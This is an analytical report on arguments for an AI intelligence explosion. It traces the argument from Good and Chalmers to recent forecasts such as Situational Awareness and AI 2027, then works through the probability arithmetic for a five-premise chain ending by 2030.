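# Conjunctive Premises in Arguments for an Intelligence Explosion

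## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress speeds up greatly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. People still direct that research, with growing help from the models they build (trained AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude). If models could do nearly all of the work, each one would help build its successor, and a more capable successor would help more. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a 2026 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, describes the next model arriving sooner and doing a larger share of the work, which brings forward the one after it.

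The idea is about sixty years old. The philosopher David Thorstad names the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell among its defenders. For most of that time, its defenders wrote about machines that nobody knew how to build. AI companies have now begun, on a small scale, to use AI in their own research. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists systems that have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new models, and run experiments to improve existing ones.

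### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, sometimes cited as 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could build others better than itself. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

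The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains in *The Singularity* why the process should repeat. A machine more intelligent than people is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it builds.

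"Unquestionably" is too strong a word for what this argument establishes. The argument assumes, among other things, that intelligence is a single property that can be compared across systems. Chalmers adopts this as a simplifying assumption and grants that a critic might reject it.

Chalmers's reasoning yields a machine more intelligent than the last but sets no minimum for the improvement. It is consistent with a series of machines in which each improvement is smaller than the one before, and such a series might level off not far above its starting point. Good gave no reason in that passage to think that the improvements would stay as large, and he gave no timetable. If each generation took thirty years to design the next, the machines would still eventually surpass human intelligence, but few people would call it an explosion. Chalmers does give a timetable. He says each step follows "soon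 after" the previous one, which he takes to mean within decades, and he considers that reading cautious.

Good also inferred what *would* happen from what a machine *could* do. Chalmers closes this gap by adding the condition that every machine does what it is capable of, and he calls anything that might prevent this a "defeater". Examples include a nuclear war and a decision, by people or by the machines, that further improvement is a bad idea.

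Finally, design is an intellectual activity, but building an AI system also takes chips, electricity and many trial runs. Greater intelligence may reduce the need for these without removing it. Ord makes the related point that even an ideal reasoner would have to perform experiments to learn about the world.

Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but the self-improvement loop needs only a system that is good at AI research. Modern versions of the argument mostly start from that weaker condition, which a system might meet while remaining poor at much else. Chalmers records that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Good was wrong about when the machine would arrive, but that doesn't settle what would happen once it did.

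### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Ord uses the term in this broad sense, which includes cases in which people do almost all the work, cases in which AI does all of it, and cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. He also includes both systems that edit their own files and systems that build new ones from scratch.

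Other definitions are much stricter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, adopt a scale based on what improves. Self-improvement is weak if a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, and strong if it gets better at improving. They place virtually all current systems in the weak class and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

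Two people can agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. In Ord's sense, it began years ago, when AI tools first helped to train other AI. The newspaper's sense would require a laboratory that no longer needed its researchers.

In any of these senses, the loop is a mechanism and an explosion is one possible result. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two and add a third term, "singularity", for the supposed end state. Chalmers traces that word to the novelist Vernor Vinge in 1983 and finds that people use it for anything from rapid, unpredictable change to intelligence that goes literally to infinity. He settles on a moderate sense, Good's intelligence explosion.

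### Three outcomes under one name

The mildest result of the loop is a temporary speed-up, in which AI takes over part of the research and progress is faster until the easy gains run out. The speed-up could be brief and barely noticeable, or it could produce several years' worth of progress in one year.

A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles in equal periods, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. Growth is faster than exponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. A company that moved from one steady growth rate to a higher steady rate would show this pattern only during the change. Afterwards its progress would be exponential again, at the higher rate.

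In the most extreme outcome, growth approaches a vertical asymptote, passing every finite level before a particular date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, in a stricter sense than Chalmers's. Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them. After one doubling the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. Any number of doublings would finish within four years.

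Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects a real quantity to go to infinity; those who use such models think the curve may fit for a time, until something outside the model takes over. He also argues that an asymptote is harder to reach than the usual equations suggest, because the time for each trip around the loop would have to shrink towards zero, and training a new model always takes some time. He thinks explosive growth is more likely to be faster than exponential but without an asymptote. The popular picture is closer to the extreme case. In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith describes the version in Vinge's novels, where AI crosses a threshold and becomes godlike almost at once.

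The definition of an intelligence explosion concerns how much progress speeds up and why, not which of these shapes it takes. A large speed-up caused by AI doing AI research would qualify even if it faded after a year, but an equally large one with some other cause would not. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examines, and attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI did not do the research behind it.

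The definition also leaves out some larger claims that people often attach to it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists three views that tend to go together: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI and so speed up its own progress, that this will quickly produce systems far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. A person can accept the first view and doubt the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise treat a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" separately.

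### Software, chips and the measurement of progress

Much of the progress in AI comes from two inputs, compute and algorithmic progress. Compute is the amount of calculation that chips perform to train and run models, and a company gets more of it by buying more or better chips. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute.

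An explosion driven by software alone would come from algorithmic progress while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. Ord gives several ways this might work. AI could make the training of the next model more efficient, adjust its own weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), or rewrite its harness (the ordinary program that connects a model to its tools). The feedback loop can also work without cleverer models. If a new method halves the compute an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which can then look for the next method. Ord remarks that many recent economic models describe only this growth in the supply of labour, so "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name for what they show.

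Chalmers had made a similar distinction between an intelligence explosion and a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster without thinking better. He argues that either could in principle happen without the other, though the two would reinforce each other.

Other versions of the argument need more or better chips, which AI might help to design or manufacture. Because that loop depends on factories, it would differ from a software loop in its timing and in who would notice it. A company could in principle run the software loop inside its existing data centres, where outsiders would see little of it. Making new chips involves suppliers, construction and spending on a scale that is hard to hide. It is less clear whether a software loop could get far on a fixed stock of chips, since human researchers need compute to test their ideas and AI systems doing research would need it too.

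Telling whether progress has sped up also requires a way to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Anthropic keeps a version for its own models, called the AECI.

With any single score, how fast AI appears to improve depends on the choice of scale, as Ord illustrates with chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale used to rate players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct. When someone reports that AI is improving twice as fast on an index, they mean that it is gaining twice as many points per year on that index, and they need a further argument to turn this into a claim about intelligence.

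### Probability and conditional premises

Good expressed no doubt when he wrote "unquestionably", but most people who take the argument seriously today would assign a probability to each of its claims. In the notation used here, P(A) is the probability that a claim A is true, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). P(B given A), which textbooks write as P(B | A), is the probability that B is true assuming A is.

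A commuter has to change trains. A is "the first train arrives on time" and B is "she catches her connection". Over 100 journeys, the first train is on time 80 times, and she catches the connection on 76 of those 80 journeys. On the other 20, she catches it only 6 times, when the second train is also late. P(A) is therefore 80 out of 100, or 0.8. P(B) counts every journey on which she catches the connection, so it is 82 out of 100, or 0.82. P(B given A) counts only journeys on which the first train is on time, so it is 76 out of 80, or 0.95.

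A premise is conditional when one judges it in this last way, assuming that the earlier premises are true. An example is Chalmers's premise "If there is AI+, there will be AI++." By AI+ he means AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and by AI++ he means AI that exceeds that human's intelligence by at least as much as the human exceeds a mouse's. Someone who thinks AI+ is very unlikely this century can still consider this premise almost certain, because it concerns only what would happen if AI+ existed.

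Assuming a premise also changes which evidence matters. To judge whether automated research would speed up AI progress, one has to imagine a company whose AI already does nearly all the research, along with whatever advances made that possible, and ask what would still limit the company's progress. Evidence from companies whose researchers use AI as an assistant bears on that question only indirectly.

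By late 2026 the dispute had turned to whether the loop was already running. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interpreted the data as showing an acceleration that could compound. Some weeks earlier, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) had argued that progress was fast but showed no such acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that sceptics of the METR study pointed to Anthropic's spending on compute, which was growing even faster.

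## The argument written out as premises

People who argue over whether the loop is already running often have different steps of the argument in mind. One person may doubt that AI can do the research at all, while another accepts that it can but doubts that this would speed anything up. Numbering the premises makes these differences easier to see. Several numbered versions have appeared since 2010, and they differ in their conclusions, their assumptions and where they include a date.

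### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers divides Good's reasoning into three premises:

1. Within centuries, people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Within decades of that, AI+ will follow, which outdoes even the cleverest human.
3. Within decades of AI+, AI++ will follow, which is far above any human.

Chalmers calls the premises equivalence, extension and amplification. Each carries the proviso "absent defeaters", as does the conclusion that there will be AI++. The time frame in the equivalence premise starts from the present, while those in the other two start from whenever the previous step happens.

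He offers two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Neither argument helps estimate whether this will happen by 2030 or by 2130.

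The extension premise depends on whether the method that produced the AI is "extendible", meaning easy to improve. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Simulating a brain isn't either, past a certain point, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

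The amplification step rests on Good's reasoning. If each machine can design a successor that improves on it by at least the same margin, enough generations will lead to AI++. This assumes that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and perhaps the best one to attack. A 10% gain might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise even 22% above its starting point, however many generations followed.

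Chalmers also restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. This version requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, a correlation between that capacity and others that people care about, and systems that use their capacities. The explosion might therefore fail because no capacity amplifies itself, or because an explosion in programming ability brings little improvement in science or anything else. The restatement fits today's debate better than the original three premises do, because AI companies are trying to automate a particular kind of work and it doesn't depend on first settling what intelligence is.

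Chalmers sorts defeaters into situational ones, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources, and motivational ones, such as a ban or a loss of interest. Either kind only keeps people or machines from using a capacity they have. The definition is deliberately narrow, because if it covered everything that could prevent an explosion, the conclusion would only be that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because a system that runs into them lacks the capacity. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but he doesn't claim that there will be no defeaters, so his conclusion stays conditional.

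### From centuries to 2027

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, reduce the argument to two claims: there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100, and if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. (A third claim, that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value and a controlled one could do enormous good, concerns what is at stake.) Again, only the first claim includes a date. The second covers what Chalmers separated into proportionality and correlation. They also drop the phrase "absent defeaters", so the two probabilities must already account for wars and bans.

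Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, recognises only one absolute prerequisite: an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, that is smart enough to understand its own design. But the article then tries to rebut seven possible limiting factors listed by the futurist Anders Sandberg, including investment, hardware and the slowness of experiments. If any of these could stop the explosion, its absence is also a premise. Delays matter less to Loosemore's argument because it has no deadline, and he counts even a century-long climb to a thousand times the human level as "an explosion of sorts".

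Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) added dates to the argument. In its second part, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he narrows the automation step to AI research, which is done on computers and so doesn't require solving robotics first. He expects AI to match or pass the best human researchers by the end of 2027. The abstract of his talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Situational Awareness* (2024), lists the trends behind that date. Compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten), with further gains from turning chatbots into agents. Once AI research is automated, he thinks a developer could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers and fit a decade of algorithmic progress, five orders of magnitude, into a year or less.

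Aschenbrenner reveals most of his remaining premises when he answers five objections. The first three are that compute for experiments may run short, that the last part of a researcher's job may resist automation, and that algorithms may have hard limits. The other two are that ideas may get harder to find, either so fast that automated researchers merely sustain the old pace or fast enough that an early burst fizzles out. None of the five is that people might decide to stop. He expects regulation to slow the spread of AI through the economy, but in his account the research continues. In his more cautious timetable, AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, more than 3 times in 2027–28 and more than 10 times in 2028–29, which still brings superintelligence by the end of the decade.

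The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, divide the argument at a milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when it will arrive. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that it arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not increase afterward. It then estimates the time from there to superintelligence, with a median of about a year and wide margins of error. The takeoff forecast is therefore a conditional premise, and a reader can accept it while rejecting the March 2027 date.

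Lifland and Jurkovic are also unusually open about what could stop the process. They assume no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no significant disruption to supply chains. They are more tentative about the step from coding to research. On a Lawfare podcast, Lifland prefaced the idea that a superhuman coder would significantly raise research productivity with "What we hypothesize". Research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and a system could write excellent code while doing either of these badly.

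The same group later moved the date but kept the argument. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because its designers now expected smaller speed-ups before full automation. That delay would move the scenario's March 2027 milestone to between March 2030 and March 2032, which is compatible with an argument that sets no deadline.

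The argument in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) does not include a date. Eth and Davidson start from systems that can automate AI research and development, and argue that these could set off a runaway feedback loop without any more chips. Their main evidence concerns returns to research effort. They also discuss two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the compute that experiments use, and suggest possible ways around both. For instance, according to a summary of the paper, better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so both might keep getting faster.

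Eth and Davidson's conclusion is only about what could happen, so it can be true even if nobody ever automates AI research, or if a government bans it soon after. Their argument also leaves open how much faster progress would become at the start and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. A loop with excellent returns might still begin slowly or soon reach those limits. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up paper, adds detailed modelling of both quantities.

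In Williams's three claims, "within a few years" applies to the automation of AI research, and the timing of the other two steps is measured from that point. He observes that each claim combines a view about direction with one about speed and scale. He thinks even the strongest sceptical arguments only count against the speed and scale. A sceptic can therefore agree that AI will do more and more AI research and that this will help, but deny that it will soon cause an explosion.

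### Five shared links

Versions of the argument differ more in vocabulary than in structure. Each requires that AI become good enough at AI research (or at design in general), that progress speed up as a result, that the gains continue, and that they matter outside the laboratory. Each also depends on a stated or unstated assumption about what might interrupt the process.

The rest of this report uses one fixed conclusion, the target claim, so that these links can be tested. The claim is that before the end of 2030, there will be a twelve-month period with at least five years' worth of AI progress at the 2024–2025 pace, mainly because AI does the research. The argument for it has five premises, and each one after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true.

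1. The automation premise: AI systems can do nearly all the work of AI research at a leading developer in time for the target claim.
2. The speed-up premise: given automation, overall AI progress becomes several times faster despite limits on compute, experiments and data.
3. The returns premise: each improvement adds more research capacity than the rising difficulty of new ideas uses up.
4. The reach premise: the gains run far before they meet a limit, and extend beyond tasks whose answers are easy to check.
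5. The continuation premise: no decision, law or outside shock stops the process first.

The table shows how each version handles the five links. A link is "explicit" if the writers state or defend it, and "implicit" if their conclusion depends on it but they do not state it.

| Version | Automation | Speed-up | Returns | Reach | Continuation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Explicit, as human-level AI | Side premise about faster hardware | Explicit | Explicit | A condition | Within centuries |
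| Muehlhauser and Salamon | Explicit, as human-level AI | Part of second claim | Part of second claim | Part of second claim | Implicit in both chances | Before 2100, first claim only |
| Situational Awareness | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Implicit | Automation by end of 2027 |
| AI 2027 (Kokotajlo and Lifland; Lifland and Jurkovic) | Explicit, for coding | Explicit, as a hypothesis | Part of takeoff forecast | Part of takeoff forecast | A condition | March 2027, then about a year |
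| Eth and Davidson | A condition | Explicit | Explicit, main subject | Mostly left to follow-up paper | Outside the claim | None |
| Williams | Explicit | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit | Implicit | "Within a few years" |

If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, meeting the target claim would take more than a fivefold speedup in software progress. In the trends from Aschenbrenner's abstract, leaving out the gains from turning chatbots into agents, compute and algorithms each contribute half an order of magnitude a year. Five years' progress is therefore five orders of magnitude. Compute would supply half an order of magnitude in a single year, so software would have to supply the other four and a half, nine times its usual yearly amount. This estimate is rough and relies on trends from 2024, but it is close to Aschenbrenner's own forecast of a tenfold acceleration in algorithmic progress.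 Faster compute growth would reduce the speedup needed from software, but too large a contribution from compute would break the condition that the acceleration come mainly from AI doing the research.

### What a deadline adds

One claim is logically stronger than another if it rules out more possibilities. The target claim is weaker than Good's in one respect, because it doesn't require machines that far surpass human intelligence. However, it is much stronger about timing, since an explosion in 2060 would confirm Good's claim but come too late to support the target claim.

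The final premise has a deadline, so the steps before it must happen earlier, and the twelve months must start by the beginning of 2030. If AI systems become able to do nearly all the research only in the middle of that year, they will be too late to produce a full year of it by the deadline, however good the returns. The speed-up then has to appear quickly, although a company may need time to reorganise its work around AI researchers. If each new model takes three months to train and has to wait for the one before it, only four generations fit into the year. Returns that would produce an explosion over twenty years are too slow, and a breakthrough in method counts only once it has improved actual models.

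The deadline also means that a delay can make the continuation premise false. Chalmers's conclusion allows centuries, so it could still hold after a twenty-year moratorium, but a two-year pause beginning in 2029 would make the target claim false. The deadline helps the premise in one way, because a few years leave less time than a century for a war or a ban.

A short deadline also rules out alternative routes. Chalmers lists brain simulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possible routes to AI, and says that enhancing human brains could also start an explosion. Over a century, researchers who fail on one route have time to try another. For an explosion by 2030, the only serious candidate is the kind of machine learning that companies already pursue, and the recent versions of the argument all rely on it.

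### One chain or many routes

In 2011 and 2012, people on the internet forum LessWrong disputed whether the argument has many routes or many requirements. Logicians call "A or B" a disjunction, which is true if at least one part is true, and "A and B" a conjunction, which is true only if both parts are. Luke Muehlhauser had written in a draft that an intelligence explosion may have a fair probability because it can happen in many ways, and that people tend to underestimate the probability of such "disjunctive" events.

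The critic Alexander Kruel disagreed in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* He gave the example of Mary, who may go to the supermarket because she is hungry, because she is thirsty or because she needs a coffee machine. Whichever reason applies, she also needs money and the shop has to be open, so listing three reasons can make the trip seem more likely than it is. Kruel thought that listing many routes to dangerous AI obscured requirements of this kind, above all that a general AI would be able to improve itself explosively.

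One reader correctly replied that the choice was false, because anyone can write any such claim in either form. Mary's trip requires money, an open shop and at least one of the three reasons, which is a conjunction with a disjunction inside it. It can also be written as three alternatives, each combining money and an open shop with a different reason: hunger, thirst or the need for a coffee machine. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, so they have the same probability. Calling an intelligence explosion conjunctive or disjunctive therefore does not change how likely it is.

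Writing out the three alternatives does show that they all require Mary to have money and the shop to be open, so no number of extra reasons can make the trip more likely than those two conditions both being met. Likewise, several ways of automating research would make the automation premise more probable, but an explosion still can't be more likely than nobody stopping it. Muehlhauser is right that multiple paths can make a single premise more probable, and Kruel is right that requirements shared by every path limit the probability of the conclusion.

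Kruel still had to show that his requirements were the right ones. A commenter told him that without describing them better, he had only left open the possibility that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell thought that the case for one AI-risk organisation depended on many questionable things, but even he remarked that any prediction can be made to sound like a long conjunction.

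In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), Kruel wrote the probability of "foom", forum slang for a sudden intelligence explosion, as P(FOOM) = P(P1∧P2∧P3∧P4∧P5), where ∧ means "and". His premises were that fast recursive self-improvement is logically possible (P1), physically possible (P2) and economically feasible (P3), that it is the default outcome of creating a general AI (P4), and that people will develop such an AI quickly (P5).

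The formula is correct, but the list contains fewer separate requirements than premises. P3 implies P1 and P2, because anything economically feasible is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. Counting a separate doubt against each would therefore count the same doubt more than once. P5 may not be a requirement, because slow progress towards a general AI is compatible with fast progress after it, and Good's argument requires only the fast progress afterwards.

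### Requirements, overlaps and gaps

In the five-premise chain, automation of "nearly all" the work is close to a true requirement. If AI takes over 70% of a job and people do the other 30% at their old speed, the whole job can go at most 3.3 times as fast. For work to go nine times as fast, as the rough accounting above requires of software, people can do no more than about 11% of it at the old speed. These limits assume that the tasks must be done one after another and that AI doesn't help with the remaining ones, so a developer might manage with somewhat less automation.

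The returns premise is the least clearly necessary. Aschenbrenner points out that a large enough one-time increase in research effort, which he calls a "level effect" after the economists' term, could produce a large surge even if the loop can't sustain itself. If progress starts at ten times its old pace and slows steadily to a standstill over twelve months, it averages five times the old pace, so the target claim comes true even though returns are failing. If progress starts at only three times the old pace, it has to accelerate during the year to average five. The argument therefore depends less on returns when the initial speed-up is larger.

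The links also overlap. Chalmers calls limits on intelligence and diminishing returns overlapping obstacles, since a limit is the point at which returns reach zero. The overlap is manageable if the speed-up premise covers the pace just after automation, the returns premise covers how that pace changes, and the reach premise covers the distance available. The automation and reach premises overlap too, because some AI research tasks, such as deciding which question is worth a month of compute, have no answer that anyone can check quickly. A system that did nearly all the research would already have gone some way beyond easily checked tasks, and anyone judging the reach premise should give the system credit for that.

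As worded, the premises don't quite guarantee the conclusion. "Several times faster" could mean three times, and returns could be good enough for acceleration but too weak to raise the average to five times the old pace before the deadline. All five premises would then be true and the conclusion false. For the conclusion to follow, the initial speed-up and the later acceleration must together produce an average of at least five times the old pace over twelve months ending by December 2030.

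With that condition added, the conclusion follows from the premises, but it could also be true even if some of them are false. A one-time surge might make it true, as might AI systems that handle four-fifths of the work and help people with the rest. The probability of the target claim is therefore at least the probability that all five premises hold.

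## How the probability of a chain of premises is calculated

The probability that all five premises hold is the product of five numbers. People can multiply the wrong numbers, or mistake the product for the probability of the target claim, which may be much higher. The figures used here for the five premises only illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody has proposed them as estimates.

### The chain rule

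On the commuter's 100 journeys, the first train was on time 80 times, and she caught her connection on 76 of those 80. Both things happened on 76 journeys out of 100, so the probability of both is 0.76. Multiplying 80/100 by 76/80 gives the same answer, because the 80s cancel. In general:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For a third event, C, treat "A and B" as a single event and use the rule again, multiplying P(A and B) by P(C given A and B). Repeating this for five premises gives the chain rule:

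P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

If each of the five factors is 0.9, their product is 0.59. If each is 0.8, the product is 0.33, and if each is 0.5, it is 0.03. Someone who considers each premise likely, with a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, should therefore think the chain is about twice as likely to contain a false premise as not.

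Multiplying in this way works whether or not the premises are independent. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The commuter's trains are not independent, and the chain rule accounts for this by using 0.95, her chance of catching the connection when the first train is on time. Multiplying the two overall probabilities, 0.8 and 0.82, would give 0.66, which is about 0.1 below the correct figure of 0.76.

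Further evidence can raise the product most when it concerns the least probable premise. Raising any one factor from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the product from 0.33 to 0.37. Raising a factor from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product. If both sides already put a premise at 0.9, even proving it would increase the product by only a ninth, so they would do better to argue about the premise they find weakest.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

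People often have a view about each premise separately but not about how the premises depend on each other. They can believe that AI will probably automate research by 2029 and that governments probably won't halt AI development this decade, without having asked how likely a halt would be if AI had automated research. Statisticians call the probability of each premise on its own a marginal probability. The marginal probabilities limit the probability of the conjunction but don't determine it.

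Suppose each of five premises has a marginal probability of 0.9. Out of 100 equally likely futures, each premise then fails in 10. If all five premises fail in the same 10 futures, the conjunction holds in the other 90. If no two premises fail in the same future, the failures take up 50 futures and the conjunction holds in the other 50. The probability of the conjunction can therefore be anything from 0.5 to 0.9.

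The Fréchet bounds are the highest and lowest possible probabilities that all the premises are true, given only the probability of each one. The upper bound is the probability of the least likely premise. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false, or zero if that is negative.

| Figure for each of five premises | All five, if each figure is conditional on the earlier premises | All five, if each figure is marginal and the dependence is unknown |
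|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 to 0.5 |

Once the probability of each of the five premises falls to 0.8, the lower bound on the probability that all are true is zero. A different premise could fail in each fifth of the possible futures, leaving none in which all five are true. That would be strange, but the individual probabilities don't rule it out.

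The philosopher Ernest Adams applied the same reasoning to arguments in general. He defined the uncertainty of a claim as 1 minus its probability, and showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. In a valid argument, the conclusion must be true if all the premises are, so it can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of their uncertainties.

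Adams's result lets a person add up the doubts about the premises without knowing how the premises are related. Doubts of 5, 5, 10, 10 and 15 percentage points come to 45, so the conclusion is at least 55% likely. The sum also works when the doubt about each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. If any premises are false, one of them must come first in the chain. The probability that the first false premise is the fourth, for example, is at most the doubt about the fourth premise given the first three.

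The rule applies to the argument for the target claim only if the condition about average pace is added to the premises, because the argument isn't valid without it. The rule also gives no guarantee once the doubts add up to 100 points, as five doubts of 20 points do.

### Common causes and backlash

Premises often depend on each other because one underlying fact affects several of them. For example, if good research mostly requires skills that today's training methods can teach, automation would come sooner, and automated researchers would waste fewer experiments and find further improvements more easily. If good research depends on something those methods can't teach, all three premises become less likely.

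Suppose that half of the possible worlds are "easy", with a probability of 0.95 for each of five premises, and half are "hard", with a probability of 0.65 for each. Within either kind of world, the premises are independent. All five hold with probability 0.77 in an easy world and 0.12 in a hard one, so the probability of the conjunction is the average of these, 0.44. Each premise has a marginal probability of 0.8, and multiplying the five marginal probabilities as if the premises were independent overall would give only 0.33.

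The chain rule gives the same 0.44 if one uses the right conditional probabilities. Before any premise has come true, the chance of being in an easy world is 0.5. Each true premise is evidence for an easy world, so the chance rises with each one, reaching 0.82 after four. The probabilities to multiply are therefore 0.80, 0.83, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90. One way people misjudge long chains is by using 0.8 for all five premises, which ignores the evidence from the earlier premises.

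Dependence can also work in the other direction. If AI research begins to speed up dramatically, governments and companies will have more reason to stop it. Suppose the first four premises each have a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, so that all four hold with probability 0.41. Suppose also that the process has a 60% chance of continuing without a halt if they hold, and a 95% chance if they don't, because there would then be little reason to stop it.

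The marginal probability of no halt is then 0.81. The last factor in the chain should instead be the probability of no halt given the earlier premises, which is 0.6. Multiplying 0.41 by 0.6 gives 0.25, while multiplying it by 0.81 gives 0.33. A forecaster could therefore be right that governments are unlikely to halt AI development and still overestimate the probability of the chain by about a third, because the forecast includes many futures in which there was nothing to halt.

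The first four premises could share a common cause while a backlash affects the fifth, and the two effects might roughly cancel. But they won't necessarily, so a person who suspects both has to estimate the size of each.

### Other ways for the conclusion to be true

The probability that all the premises are true is only a minimum for the probability of the target claim, which could still come true if some premises are false. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI risk, in which six conditions must all hold, with one by the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which any of several conditions is enough. The page calls both types of model simplifications.

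If C is the conclusion and "all" means that every premise is true, then:

P(C) = P(C given all) × P(all) + P(C given not all) × P(not all)

P(C given not all) is hard to judge as a single number because "not all" covers both a developer narrowly missing full automation and a treaty shutting down the whole field. It is easier to consider the probability of the target claim separately for each premise that could be the first to fail. The table does this for five premises, each with a conditional probability of 0.8. The third column gives an illustrative probability that the target claim comes true despite that failure.

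| First premise to fail | Probability of that | Target claim true anyway | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Speed-up | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| Returns | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.032 |
| Reach | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Continuation | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The returns premise has the highest figure in the third column because a one-time surge could be enough to meet the target. A loop that also used AI to make more and better chips might help too, provided AI research remained the main cause of the acceleration. The continuation premise has a zero because that premise fails only if something stops the process before the target is met.

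The other routes contribute 0.07 in total, which modestly raises the probability from 0.33 for the conjunction alone to 0.40. They matter much more when the conjunction is improbable. With five premises at 0.5, the conjunction has a probability of 0.03. If the conclusion still has a probability of 0.1 when at least one premise is false, its total probability is 0.13. Reporting 0.03 as the probability of an explosion would then understate it by a factor of about four.

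These calculations assume that P(C given all) is 1, which requires the extra condition about average pace. Without that condition, P(C given all) might be 0.9, and the total would be 0.37. The probability of the conjunction would no longer be a guaranteed lower bound on P(C).

### The dispute over dwindling probabilities

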